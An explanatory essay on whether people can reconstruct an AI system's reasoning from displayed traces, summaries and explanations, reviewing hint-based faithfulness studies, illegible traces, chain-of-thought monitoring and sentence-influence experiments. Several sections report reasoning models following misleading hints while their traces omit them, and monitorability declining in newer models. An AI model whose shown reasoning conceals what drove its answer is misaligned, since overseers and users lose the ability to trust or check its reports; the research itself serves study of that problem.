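# Can users reconstruct an AI system's reasoning from what it shows them?

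## What do AI systems show of their reasoning, and what would it take to reconstruct it?

Many AI systems now show reasons with their answers. A chatbot prints a passage labelled "Thoughts" above its reply, a homework helper adds a worked explanation, and a loan-scoring program lists the application entries that counted most. For most users, these displays are nearly the only evidence of how the system reached its answer. Reconstruction is a person's ability to work out and reproduce the reasoning behind an answer. It is measured by what the person can do after reading the display, because someone who feels well informed may still be unable to repeat the steps.

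Most of these systems are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers have trained the newer ones, known as reasoning models, to write out their working before answering. Suppose someone asks such a model what a £50 coat costs after a shop takes off 20% and then a further 10%. The model answers £36, and the user might see any of four things alongside that answer.

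A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its final answer. If asked the price of a £50 coat after a 20% discount and then a further 10% discount, a model might write, "20% of 50 is 10, leaving 40. 10% of 40 is 4, leaving 36. Adding the discounts would give 35, but the second one applies to the reduced price, so the answer is 36." A reasoning summary is a shorter text that a model writes from the trace, which might be only "I applied the discounts in turn and checked the result." A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed. Feature attribution scores or highlights each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, so it might highlight "£50", "20%" and "10%" but not "coat".

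These displays can come from a different model than the one that produced the answer. For a user study, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took answers and raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but used GPT-4o-mini to summarise the traces and DeepSeek V3 to write the post-hoc explanations. Feature attributions come from older work on narrower systems, such as image classifiers.

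Layout also matters. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a user sees it, such as one continuous chain, a plan followed by its execution, or a list of subproblems.

### What the providers display

Which of these a user can see depends first on the provider. App developers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange requests and replies, so they can show users only what the API returns. OpenAI and Anthropic return no readable raw traces from their hosted models as of late 2026, and Google's API returned none as of August.

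According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the visible reasoning is always a summary, written by a different model from the one that answers. The summary is off by default on the Claude 5 models and some late Claude 4 models, so developers have to request it. No setting returns the raw text. On several of the newest models, a user who asks for the internal reasoning in the reply may get a refusal. Anthropic says it summarises partly to prevent misuse. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, returned its full thinking. Anthropic's older guide, *extended thinking*, says that when the Claude 4 models moved to summaries, developers with a rare need for the full text could still contact the sales team.

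OpenAI has much the same policy, according to its guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. The API does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and it returns a summary only when the developer requests one. By default, developers get a count of the hidden tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

As of August 2026, Google's *Gemini thinking* says that for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, the API returns only summaries, and only on request. Agent Studio, a Google Cloud tool for trying out prompts, shows summaries by default in an expandable panel. The introduction to Google Cloud's *Thinking* promises a view of the "full thinking process", but the guide later describes the panel's contents as abbreviated. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese-language Google guide that covers the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, tells developers to be ready for thought blocks whose summary is empty or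 missing.

The makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models and see every token they generate, including the trace. That access allowed Palod and colleagues to use DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also provide their raw chain of thought, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing it to end users. OpenRouter routes requests to many companies' models, and according to its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*, most models and providers make their reasoning tokens available, with OpenAI's o-series as an exception. A person using an app built on an open-weight model may therefore see the raw trace, a summary or nothing, depending on what the app's developer chooses.

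Summaries vary a good deal in how much they contain. One in Anthropic's guide, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, includes every division in Euclid's algorithm, so a reader could redo the calculation from it. OpenAI's sample, for the capital of France, calls Paris a well-known fact and then discusses tone, including the idea of adding "a hint of that charm". It doesn't explain how the model arrived at Paris, though there may be no steps to report for a remembered fact. These samples are hard to generalise from because the companies chose them. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, but an outsider cannot check this for any given answer because Anthropic returns the full text only in encrypted form.

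### Five tests of reconstruction

A reader might be able to do at least five things with a display of this kind, and each can serve as a test. The coat example can illustrate all of them.

1. Restate the steps. The reader reports that 20% off £50 leaves £40 and that 10% off £40 leaves £36. Someone with a good memory can pass without any idea why the second discount comes off £40.
2. Say which steps mattered. The answer depends on taking the 10% from the reduced price. It does not depend on the order of the discounts (10% first gives £45, and then £36 again), and the aside about £35 could drop out of the trace without changing the result.
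3. Predict the model on a new case. The new coat costs £80, with 25% off and then 20% off. A reader who has seen the model apply one discount after the other predicts £48. If the model in fact adds percentages when the numbers look easy, the correct prediction is £44, although £44 is the wrong price.
4. Solve a similar problem without the model. With the screen off, the reader works out which single discount would have had the same effect as 20% and then 10%. It is 28%, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
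5. Judge whether the answer is right. Suppose the system had answered £35 and explained that 20% and 10% make 30%. The reader has to reject it.

The tests are only roughly in order of increasing difficulty, and they measure different things. Predicting the model's answers tests whether readers understand the model, including any mistakes it tends to make. Researchers usually score prediction by comparing readers who have an explanation with readers who have none. Solving a similar problem tests whether readers understand discounts. "The reasoning behind an answer" can mean an argument that supports £36 or the process by which the model produced that answer, and a reader who fully recovers the argument may still be quite wrong about the process.

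A numerate reader can solve the next discount problem, and spot a wrong price, without seeing the display. An experiment to test the display therefore also needs problems that its participants cannot already solve. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates questions from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. The participants knew enough science to engage with an explanation, but mostly too little to check the answer themselves. Lim and colleagues instead asked participants which step in a trace was the key one and which steps supported it. In a separate task, they planted a single error in a trace and asked participants to find it.

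### Following the whole computation

All five tests are weaker than an older standard. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A shop till that multiplies by 0.8 and then by 0.9 meets this definition, and so does a short decision tree. Whether a model meets it depends more on its size than its type. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough variables, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

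No one could work through a large language model's computation by hand in a reasonable time. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates. A model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore performs about 20 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 600 years to finish the first token. A raw trace does not shorten the job, because it contains only the outputs of these computations and none of the arithmetic in between.

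So researchers now usually use "simulatability" in a weaker sense, to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs. This is useful to measure, but it shows little about whether the person has followed the model's mechanism, just as people can often predict what a friend will order in a restaurant without any access to the friend's brain.

### Being told the reason and understanding it

Even for the argument alone, leaving the machine aside, there is a gap between having the reason and being able to use it. The philosopher Alison Hills gave an account of this gap in *Understanding Why* (2016), which grew out of her work on moral testimony. A person who hears from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong may come to know that it is wrong, and if the friend adds the reason, may know that as well. Hills denies that this is enough for understanding why it is wrong. On her account,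 if q is the reason why p, someone who understands why p has a kind of intellectual control over the link between the two. Such a person can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p, and explain it in their own words;
- draw the conclusion p from q, and supply q as the explanation when given p;
- do the same with a similar but different pair, p′ and q′.

For the coat, p is that the price is £36, and q is that each discount applies to the price at that point. A user who reads q in a summary and repeats it to someone else knows the reason. If the price of a different coat starts at £50, rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, a user with Hills's kind of control will see that it ends at £48, because the fall applies to a larger sum than the rise did, while a user who can only repeat q may well say £50.

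Hills's abilities closely match restating the steps and solving a similar problem. They cover prediction only if p changes from "the coat costs £36" to "the model answered £36". The similar pair is then another prompt and whatever would drive the model's answer to it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires more than knowledge, and Paulina Sliwa has argued that understanding why something is so is just knowing why it is so. The dispute matters little for testing readers, since both sides can accept that a user who works out £48 has a better grasp than one who can only repeat the sentence.

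### Faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

Whether a reader passes any of these tests depends partly on the explanation the system displays. Explanations can be judged on three qualities that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow it. An explanation can lack any one of these and still have the other two.

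A model might have seen the coat problem so often in training that it produced £36 from memory, even though its trace set out the two subtractions. The trace would be easy to follow and convincing, but it would not describe how the model reached the answer. Experimenters have found real chains of thought that omit what determined the answer. For this reason, Lim and colleagues do not treat traces as faithful records of a model's computation.

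An explanation can be implausible even though it is easy to follow and accurately reports the model's reasoning. This happens if the model adds discounts of 20% and 10%, takes 30% off to get £35, and explains that it did so. The implausibility is helpful here, because a shopper who knows how successive discounts work will see the mistake.

Legibility matters because a trace can be accurate and faithful and still make it hard for users to locate an error, as Lim and colleagues note. For example, a trace might record the true route to £36 but run to six pages, compute the price in pounds, pence and fractions, abandon two approaches and change notation halfway. Its thoroughness may well persuade a reader who could not find the line where the 10% came off. A summary would be easier to follow, but it would add a second place for faithfulness to fail, because the trace has to match the computation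 and the summary has to match the trace.

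## Does the displayed text record how the answer was produced?

Suppose a shopper tells a model that a friend makes the price of the discounted coat £35. The model answers £35, and in its trace it adds 20% and 10%, takes 30% off £50 and never mentions the friend. A careful reader could conclude that this model adds successive discounts. If the friend's remark led to the answer, the reader has reconstructed the wrong reasoning and will mispredict the model's answer if the friend guesses £38 instead. Reading the trace more closely would not help, because it omits the friend's influence.

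An unfaithful text affects some tests more than others. The reader of this trace can still restate its steps and reject £35 by checking the arithmetic. But no one could use the trace to work out what decided the answer, or what the model would do next. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) nonetheless estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset, 244 treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

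### Adding a hint

Researchers test faithfulness by adding a feature to a prompt that could bias the answer, then checking whether it appears in the chain of thought. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built sets of similar prompts that differed in one such feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature changed the final answers but didn't appear in any of the chains of thought.

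The version that researchers now use on reasoning models has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, say B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves from C to B. Only the hint has changed, so it is very probably the cause.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which it does.

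*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that sway their answers, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of completeness. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more often, the rate of acknowledgement stayed below 2%.

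Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions from two sets: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 runs, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The rate also depended a good deal on the kind of hint.

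| Hint | Claim in the prompt | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

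Traces most often left out the two hints closest to ordinary conversation. Users rarely paste in a stolen answer key, but they often mention what somebody else thinks or remind a chatbot what it told them before.

Young's figure for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% in the earlier study. He suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge counted more things as an acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can change the result considerably. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods. A keyword search gave 74.4%, keywords followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel but seventh under Sonnet.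 None of these percentages should therefore be treated as a fixed property of a model. Under all three methods, though, a sizeable minority of the swayed answers, between 17% and 30%, came with a trace that did not acknowledge the hint.

There is less evidence on the newest closed models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared several of them and found that Gemini 3 Flash followed a simple cue most often, while GPT-5.5 followed it less often but was the most likely not to mention it. Outsiders see at most a summary of GPT-5.5's trace, so some of those omissions may come from the model that writes the summary.

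### What an omission shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects to the hint experiments on the ground that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being inaccurate. A language model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so any account of it in sentences has to select and compress. Giving models a larger token budget raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that short limits caused many of the omissions. The paper also used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third, and found that hints could change the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentioned them.

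The coat example shows how that might happen. The friend's £35 makes the model more likely to write "add the discounts", and that line then leads to £35. The line is a real cause of the answer, and the trace omits only why the model wrote it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that statements in a trace usually help produce the answer, and that models leave out the source of a nudge because naming it wouldn't help. This would explain the omission without assuming that the model is trying to hide anything.

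Some experiments may count harmless omissions as failures. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many traces did not mention the cue. The paper treats these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness, but if the model ignored the cue, the trace may have left out nothing that mattered.

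These are good reasons not to call every trace that omits an influence a fabrication. But a user who wants to predict the model's answer tomorrow, when the friend guesses £38, needs to know that the friend's guess affects it. An incomplete trace leaves the user without that information, just as a false one would.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Hint experiments test whether the trace leaves out a cause of the answer. Researchers can also test whether the steps in the trace affected the answer, most directly by altering those steps and checking whether the answer changes. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished a causal chain, in which the question leads to the steps and the steps lead to the answer, from a common cause, in which the question produces the steps and the answer separately. With a common cause,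 the model is explaining an answer that it reached some other way.

Bao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, by replacing the numbers in its written steps with random ones. On school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, so the answer depended on the steps. On additions of six- and nine-digit numbers, accuracy went from 78.2% to 76.4%, not a significant change. Supplying perfect steps for the additions did not improve accuracy either. But when they left the steps alone and added a sentence suggesting a wrong sum, accuracy on the additions dropped to 22.8%. The model wrote in the same style for both tasks, so a reader could not have told from the style that the steps determined the answer in the word problems but had little effect on it in the additions.

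In a 2025 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University urged researchers to stop anthropomorphising the tokens in a trace as reasoning or thinking. They argue that training rewards correct final answers and rarely requires the text before them to be correct or readable. Training can therefore reinforce any tokens that make the right answer more likely, whether or not they form a valid argument. For example, the phrase "wait, let me check" might improve the odds of a good answer even if the model checks nothing.

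Some of the support comes from experiments in which Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from scratch to solve mazes, summarised in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The training traces came from A*, a route-finding algorithm whose every step a program can verify. The validity of a model's trace was only loosely related to whether its route was right. Accuracy also held up when the training data paired mazes with the wrong traces, and the length of a trace did not track how much computation the maze required.

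Bhambri and colleagues ran a similar test in ordinary language. They used open-book questions, which come with a list of facts, because a program can check the trace in two parts. One question is who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University. A correct trace contains the relation between the two jobs ("during"), followed by the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The researchers further trained versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on such questions. They trained some versions on answers alone, some on answers with correct traces, and some on answers with traces that contained the wrong relation and the wrong facts. The final answers in the training data were always right.

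On CoTemp QA, a dataset about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.9% after training on correct traces, 60.3% after training on answers alone and 63.9% after training on incorrect traces. Correct traces did best on a second dataset, and answers alone did best on a third, bAbI. Overall, the paper reports, correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. That figure may be low partly because the models seldom produced correct traces. Even after training on correct ones, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation in only 47% of CoTemp cases. Right answers also often came with wrong traces, a combination found in 71.5% of bAbI cases.

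The experiment shows that a right answer can follow a wrong trace, and that fluent, well-formed steps are weak evidence about what produced the answer. It is less informative about large reasoning models, because the student models were tiny and imitated a two-sentence template on questions that often did not need one. Both models scored above 96% on bAbI after training on answers alone. When the team repeated the CoTemp test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, incorrect traces led to slightly lower scores than correct ones, at 79.3% against 82.0%.

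### Traces that help models and tire readers

In the second half of the study, Bhambri and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models on different kinds of text for the CoTemp questions. Training on raw traces from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The researchers then hired 100 people and assigned 25 to each kind of text. Each participant read five questions with answers and traces, and rated them on five-point scales. The first row below gives the paper's own averages, and the other rows give averages calculated the same way from its published ratings.

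| Text shown | Interpretability (higher is better) | Cognitive load (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 traces | 3.39 | 4.59 |
| Summaries of R1 traces | 4.48 | 2.43 |
| Post-hoc explanations | 4.28 | 2.50 |
| Correct traces written by a program | 4.77 | 2.53 |

So people had the most trouble using the text that worked best for training models. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a companion paper, found a significant gap between R1 traces and program-written ones on every scale. It concludes that developers should write separate explanations for users and leave the traces for models to use.

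The ratings measure how the texts felt to read. No one asked the participants to restate a step or predict an answer. Under "faithfulness", participants rated whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts in the passage. Readers can judge both without knowing how the model worked. The favourite texts were also two sentences long, so brevity probably accounts for some of their score.

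R1's traces in that study were wordy but readable, which is not true of all traces. For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave GPQA Diamond questions to 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, and had a language model grade the traces for legibility. The six Claude models' traces stayed readable, but the other four reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3 235B) all sometimes produced text that a person could not follow. The illegible text usually started late in the trace. One R1 trace on a chemistry problem opens with an orderly restatement of the question, later refers to "the benz Sibelius", and near the end contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". The final answers were always legible, so a user who saw only the answer could not have known that parts of the trace were illegible.

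It is unclear whether the garbled text helps the model answer. When Jose cut off QwQ's traces where they became illegible and made the model answer immediately, wrong answers rose by 36%. Yet across 100 attempts at each question, legibility had almost no correlation with success (r = 0.061). Commenters pointed out that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later. One expected that deleting only the nonsense, and retraining the model to do without it, would lower performance by less than 3%. Jose repeated the cut with smaller chunks and got similar results, though this does not fully answer the objection. Another commenter had trouble reproducing the scores for R1 and found that graders disagreed, sometimes marking down passages of coherent Chinese. Either way, a reader cannot restate such a passage or tell whether it is safe to skip.

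### What a shorter text leaves out

Summaries spare users most of this, but the main providers withhold the traces behind them, so users can't compare the two. Open-weight models offer the closest substitute, because they display a trace and then an answer with its own short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the trace and the answer for words connected with the hint.

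Words connected with the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of the cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The models differed greatly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the hint 819 times, and 93.0% of its traces contained such words, but none of its answers did. For DeepSeek R1, the words appeared only in the trace in 23.7% of cases. Answers mentioned the professor more often than they mentioned the model's supposed earlier answer. Both texts mentioned the professor in 58.8% of the relevant cases, while the supposed earlier answer was mentioned only in the trace in 72.2%.

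The keyword method probably overstates the contrast between traces and answers. A trace is thousands of tokens long, and the list included everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long text may contain by chance. An answer is also meant to address the question, not to summarize the trace. Young's count still shows that a short text can sound complete even when it omits the influence that decided the answer.

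A summary can omit doubts as well as influences. Bhambri and colleagues print one R1 trace about the French politician Gilbert Collard beside a text labelled as its summary. The question asks which position he held while he was a member of the European Parliament. In the trace, R1 finds two positions that qualify and chooses general secretary of his party, partly because the question uses the singular. It sets aside two other entries, one of which makes him an Anglican bishop, as possible errors in the data. The summary keeps both qualifying positions and calls general secretary "the most relevant", but omits the point about the singular and the suspected data errors. It also places his move to another party after his time in the European Parliament, which the trace does not.

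The instructions help explain this. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for a clear, concise account of "key events and outcomes" in under 100 words. Such an account tends to keep conclusions and leave out hesitations, which are often what a user would most want to see before relying on an answer.

### When the model needs the written steps

The hints in most of these experiments are easy to use. A model can use "the professor thinks it is B" without writing anything down, so its trace may not mention the professor. Harder problems can involve calculations with many dependent stages, and because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, it has to store intermediate results somewhere. If the model can only reach the answer by writing things down, the writing must be part of the computation.

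METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It repeated Anthropic's clue tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models could not solve or guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The researchers then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email exchange reveals that the answer is four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. To measure how much a model needed its reasoning trace, they asked it to decode each clue without one and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer. By this measure, every model could easily decode three of Anthropic's original clues, including the one about the professor.

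METR found only three plausible cases of unfaithfulness in 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to decode without writing. It counted a trace as faithful if the trace either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Under a stricter rule that required acknowledgement, the traces were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. Under the looser rule, a trace that attributed the numbers to a dream would count as faithful if it showed the multiplication and addition. A user could recover the calculation from that trace but would be wrong about where it came from.

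METR also built an automatic detector from OpenAI's o3, giving it the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, so even an incomplete trace can reveal that the model used a clue. This is the best evidence that traces contain information about how a model reached its answer. However, METR had tuned the detector on examples of both kinds, and an ordinary user reading one trace for the first time has no such preparation. METR had also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

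The protection lasts only as long as the model needs to write out its reasoning. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that this need varies with the model and the task. A stronger model may do without writing what its predecessor had to spell out. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's traces, meaning how well an observer can detect from them what the model is doing, had decreased. The trace is most likely to contain the real work when the question is hard, but Jose found that hard questions also produce the most text that human readers can't follow.

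## Can readers tell which steps led to which?

When a trace contains the calculation that produced the answer, a reader still has to find it among everything else the model wrote. This is easy in the coat example, because the line that gives £40 leads to the line that gives £36. But real traces can run to hundreds of sentences, many of them plans, doubts, false starts and restatements of the question. To tell which steps mattered, a reader has to work out how these sentences depend on one another.

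Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in an AI's reasoning text led to which. Participants saw a sentence from the text and tried to identify which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. How to interpret this result depends on how the researchers determined the correct answer.

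### The deletion test

Levy and colleagues define influence by deletion. Write M(T) for the sentence a model produces after reading text T, which consists of the question and the trace so far. An earlier sentence c influences the next sentence, called the target, if M(T) and M(T without c) differ in meaning. To apply the definition, the researchers did the following:

1. They had the model solve a problem at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the most probable next token. The same text then always gets the same continuation, so any change in the target must come from the deletion.
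2. They deleted one earlier sentence, left all the others in place, and had the model write the target again.
3. They had a language model rate the similarity of the old and new targets. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and they dropped the cases in between. They also checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

At least one sentence must separate the deleted sentence from the target. Otherwise, the model resumes from the point where it first wrote the deleted sentence and writes it again.

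The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each solved the same 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers made 50 questions from these 30 traces, each with one influential sentence and three that had no influence on the target. They recruited 80 native English speakers with degrees and paid bonuses for high scores. Each question included a hint showing how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

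Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Background in science or technology, level of education and frequency of AI use made no significant difference. People spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, but those who took longer did no better. Only the model that produced the trace mattered. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. Since 20.9% is below chance, something in the Qwen questions must have drawn people towards the wrong options.

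On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. According to the body of the paper, that option was right 40% of the time, or on ten of the 25 questions. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Chance would give about six right answers on average, but it would give ten or more about 7% of the time.

### A question about sprints

One of the paper's examples shows what participants were up against. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the problem asks how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options, in the order in which they appear in the trace, are:

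- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C. Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. B is the natural choice because it is the only option that mentions the length of a sprint, but the model doesn't need it, presumably because the 60 metres also appears in the question.

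So the deletion changes what the model writes next, but there is no sign that it changes the solution. The procedure stops at the target sentence and doesn't record the final answer, though the model would almost certainly still reach 540 metres on a problem this easy. A reader who picks B correctly matches the target to the sentence that contains the same fact, but misses that a stock phrase affects the order in which the model sets out its working. Nothing in the text would reveal that effect.

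The paper prints eight questions on which at least half the participants agreed. The popular choice was right in four of them. Four of the eight appear below.

| Target sentence | Most popular choice | Influential sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same sentence |
| Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep |
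| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs increased the value by 150% |
| "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." |

In each case the popular choice is sensible because it supplies a number, a rule or an instruction that bears on the target. The model's next sentence sometimes depends on that choice, as in the first row, but not always.

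### What the test misses

The sheep question shows a weakness in the measure. The step 4 × 20 depends on the fact that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and most participants chose this fact. But the trace repeats it in the sentence just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy has no effect. Because the measure deletes only one sentence at a time, it can rate any fact that a trace states twice as uninfluential, even if deleting both copies would have a large effect.

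Readers could not have done well just by ruling out repeated facts, though. The sentence "Seattle has 20 sheep" also repeats a number from the problem and an earlier sentence of the trace, but deleting it changes the target.

The test also leaves out indirect influence. Suppose "let me break this down step by step" led the model to write "First, let's understand the components here", which in turn led to everything after it. When the researchers delete the first sentence, the second stays in place, so the test misses any influence that passed through the second.

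Temperature 0 also has a drawback. If a model is 51% likely to continue one way and 49% likely to continue another, a deletion that slightly reverses those odds counts as a complete change, while a deletion that cuts the likelihood of the original continuation from 95% to 60% counts as no change. Some of the "influential" sentences may therefore have shifted the odds only slightly.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misread how models use their own reasoning text, and that models use language under very different rules from ours. The score does show that ordinary readers, without practice or feedback, cannot tell from a trace which sentence the model's next one depends on, which limits how much of the reasoning they can reconstruct. For example, in the glasses question in the last row of the table, if "Okay, let's see" is missing from the start of the trace, the model goes straight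 to the total without checking its sum. A user might care whether the model checks its work, but wouldn't think to look for the cause in its opening words.

But the score doesn't show that readers misunderstood the argument. Nobody asked them which facts the answer depended on or whether a calculation followed from the one before, and with problems this simple most could probably have answered correctly. The study also had no comparison with human writing. If someone crossed out "let me break this down" in a student's rough working, readers might be just as bad at guessing what the student would write next.

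### Effects on the final answer

For most users, the influence that matters is on the answer and not on the next sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured it by letting the model rewrite everything that follows. They stopped a trace just before a sentence S and had the model finish it 100 times, then did the same from just after S. From the first set they kept only the runs in which the model replaced S with a sentence of a different meaning. The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of answers, which they calculated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

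importance of S = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the share of runs that reach answer a without S, Q(a) is the share that reach it with S, and the sum is over all answers. The measure is zero if S makes no difference to these shares, and it grows as they differ more. Because the model can change every later sentence, the measure includes indirect effects that the deletion test leaves out.

The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first the model is on course to answer 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front doesn't count. In the 13th sentence the model decides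 to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of answering correctly rises sharply. Dozens of sentences of arithmetic follow, but that decision had already made most of them likely.

The same pattern held across the 20 traces in the study. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. This makes the sprint question look a little less strange, since "let me break this down step by step" is also a planning sentence. Unlike that sentence, the 13th sentence here contains a plan that a reader could recognise as a change of method.

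Bogdan and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, called attention masking. They blocked the model's access to one sentence while it processed the later ones, and measured how much its predictions for each later sentence shifted. The average correlation between masking and resampling estimates of which sentence affected which was only 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods should agree more closely if influence is a single, well-defined quantity. The researchers consider the observed agreement substantial, given that the methods capture partly different kinds of effect and the resampling estimates are noisy. Still, a reader whose answers matched one measure exactly could score badly on the other, so 29% against the deletion test is not a general score for understanding influence.

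### Steps that look the same

The wording of a step may not reveal how much it affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found two steps in one geometry trace that read almost alike. One raises the possibility that the model made an error in the problem setup, and the other that the error is in the coordinates of point A. The general doubt had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the specific one uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

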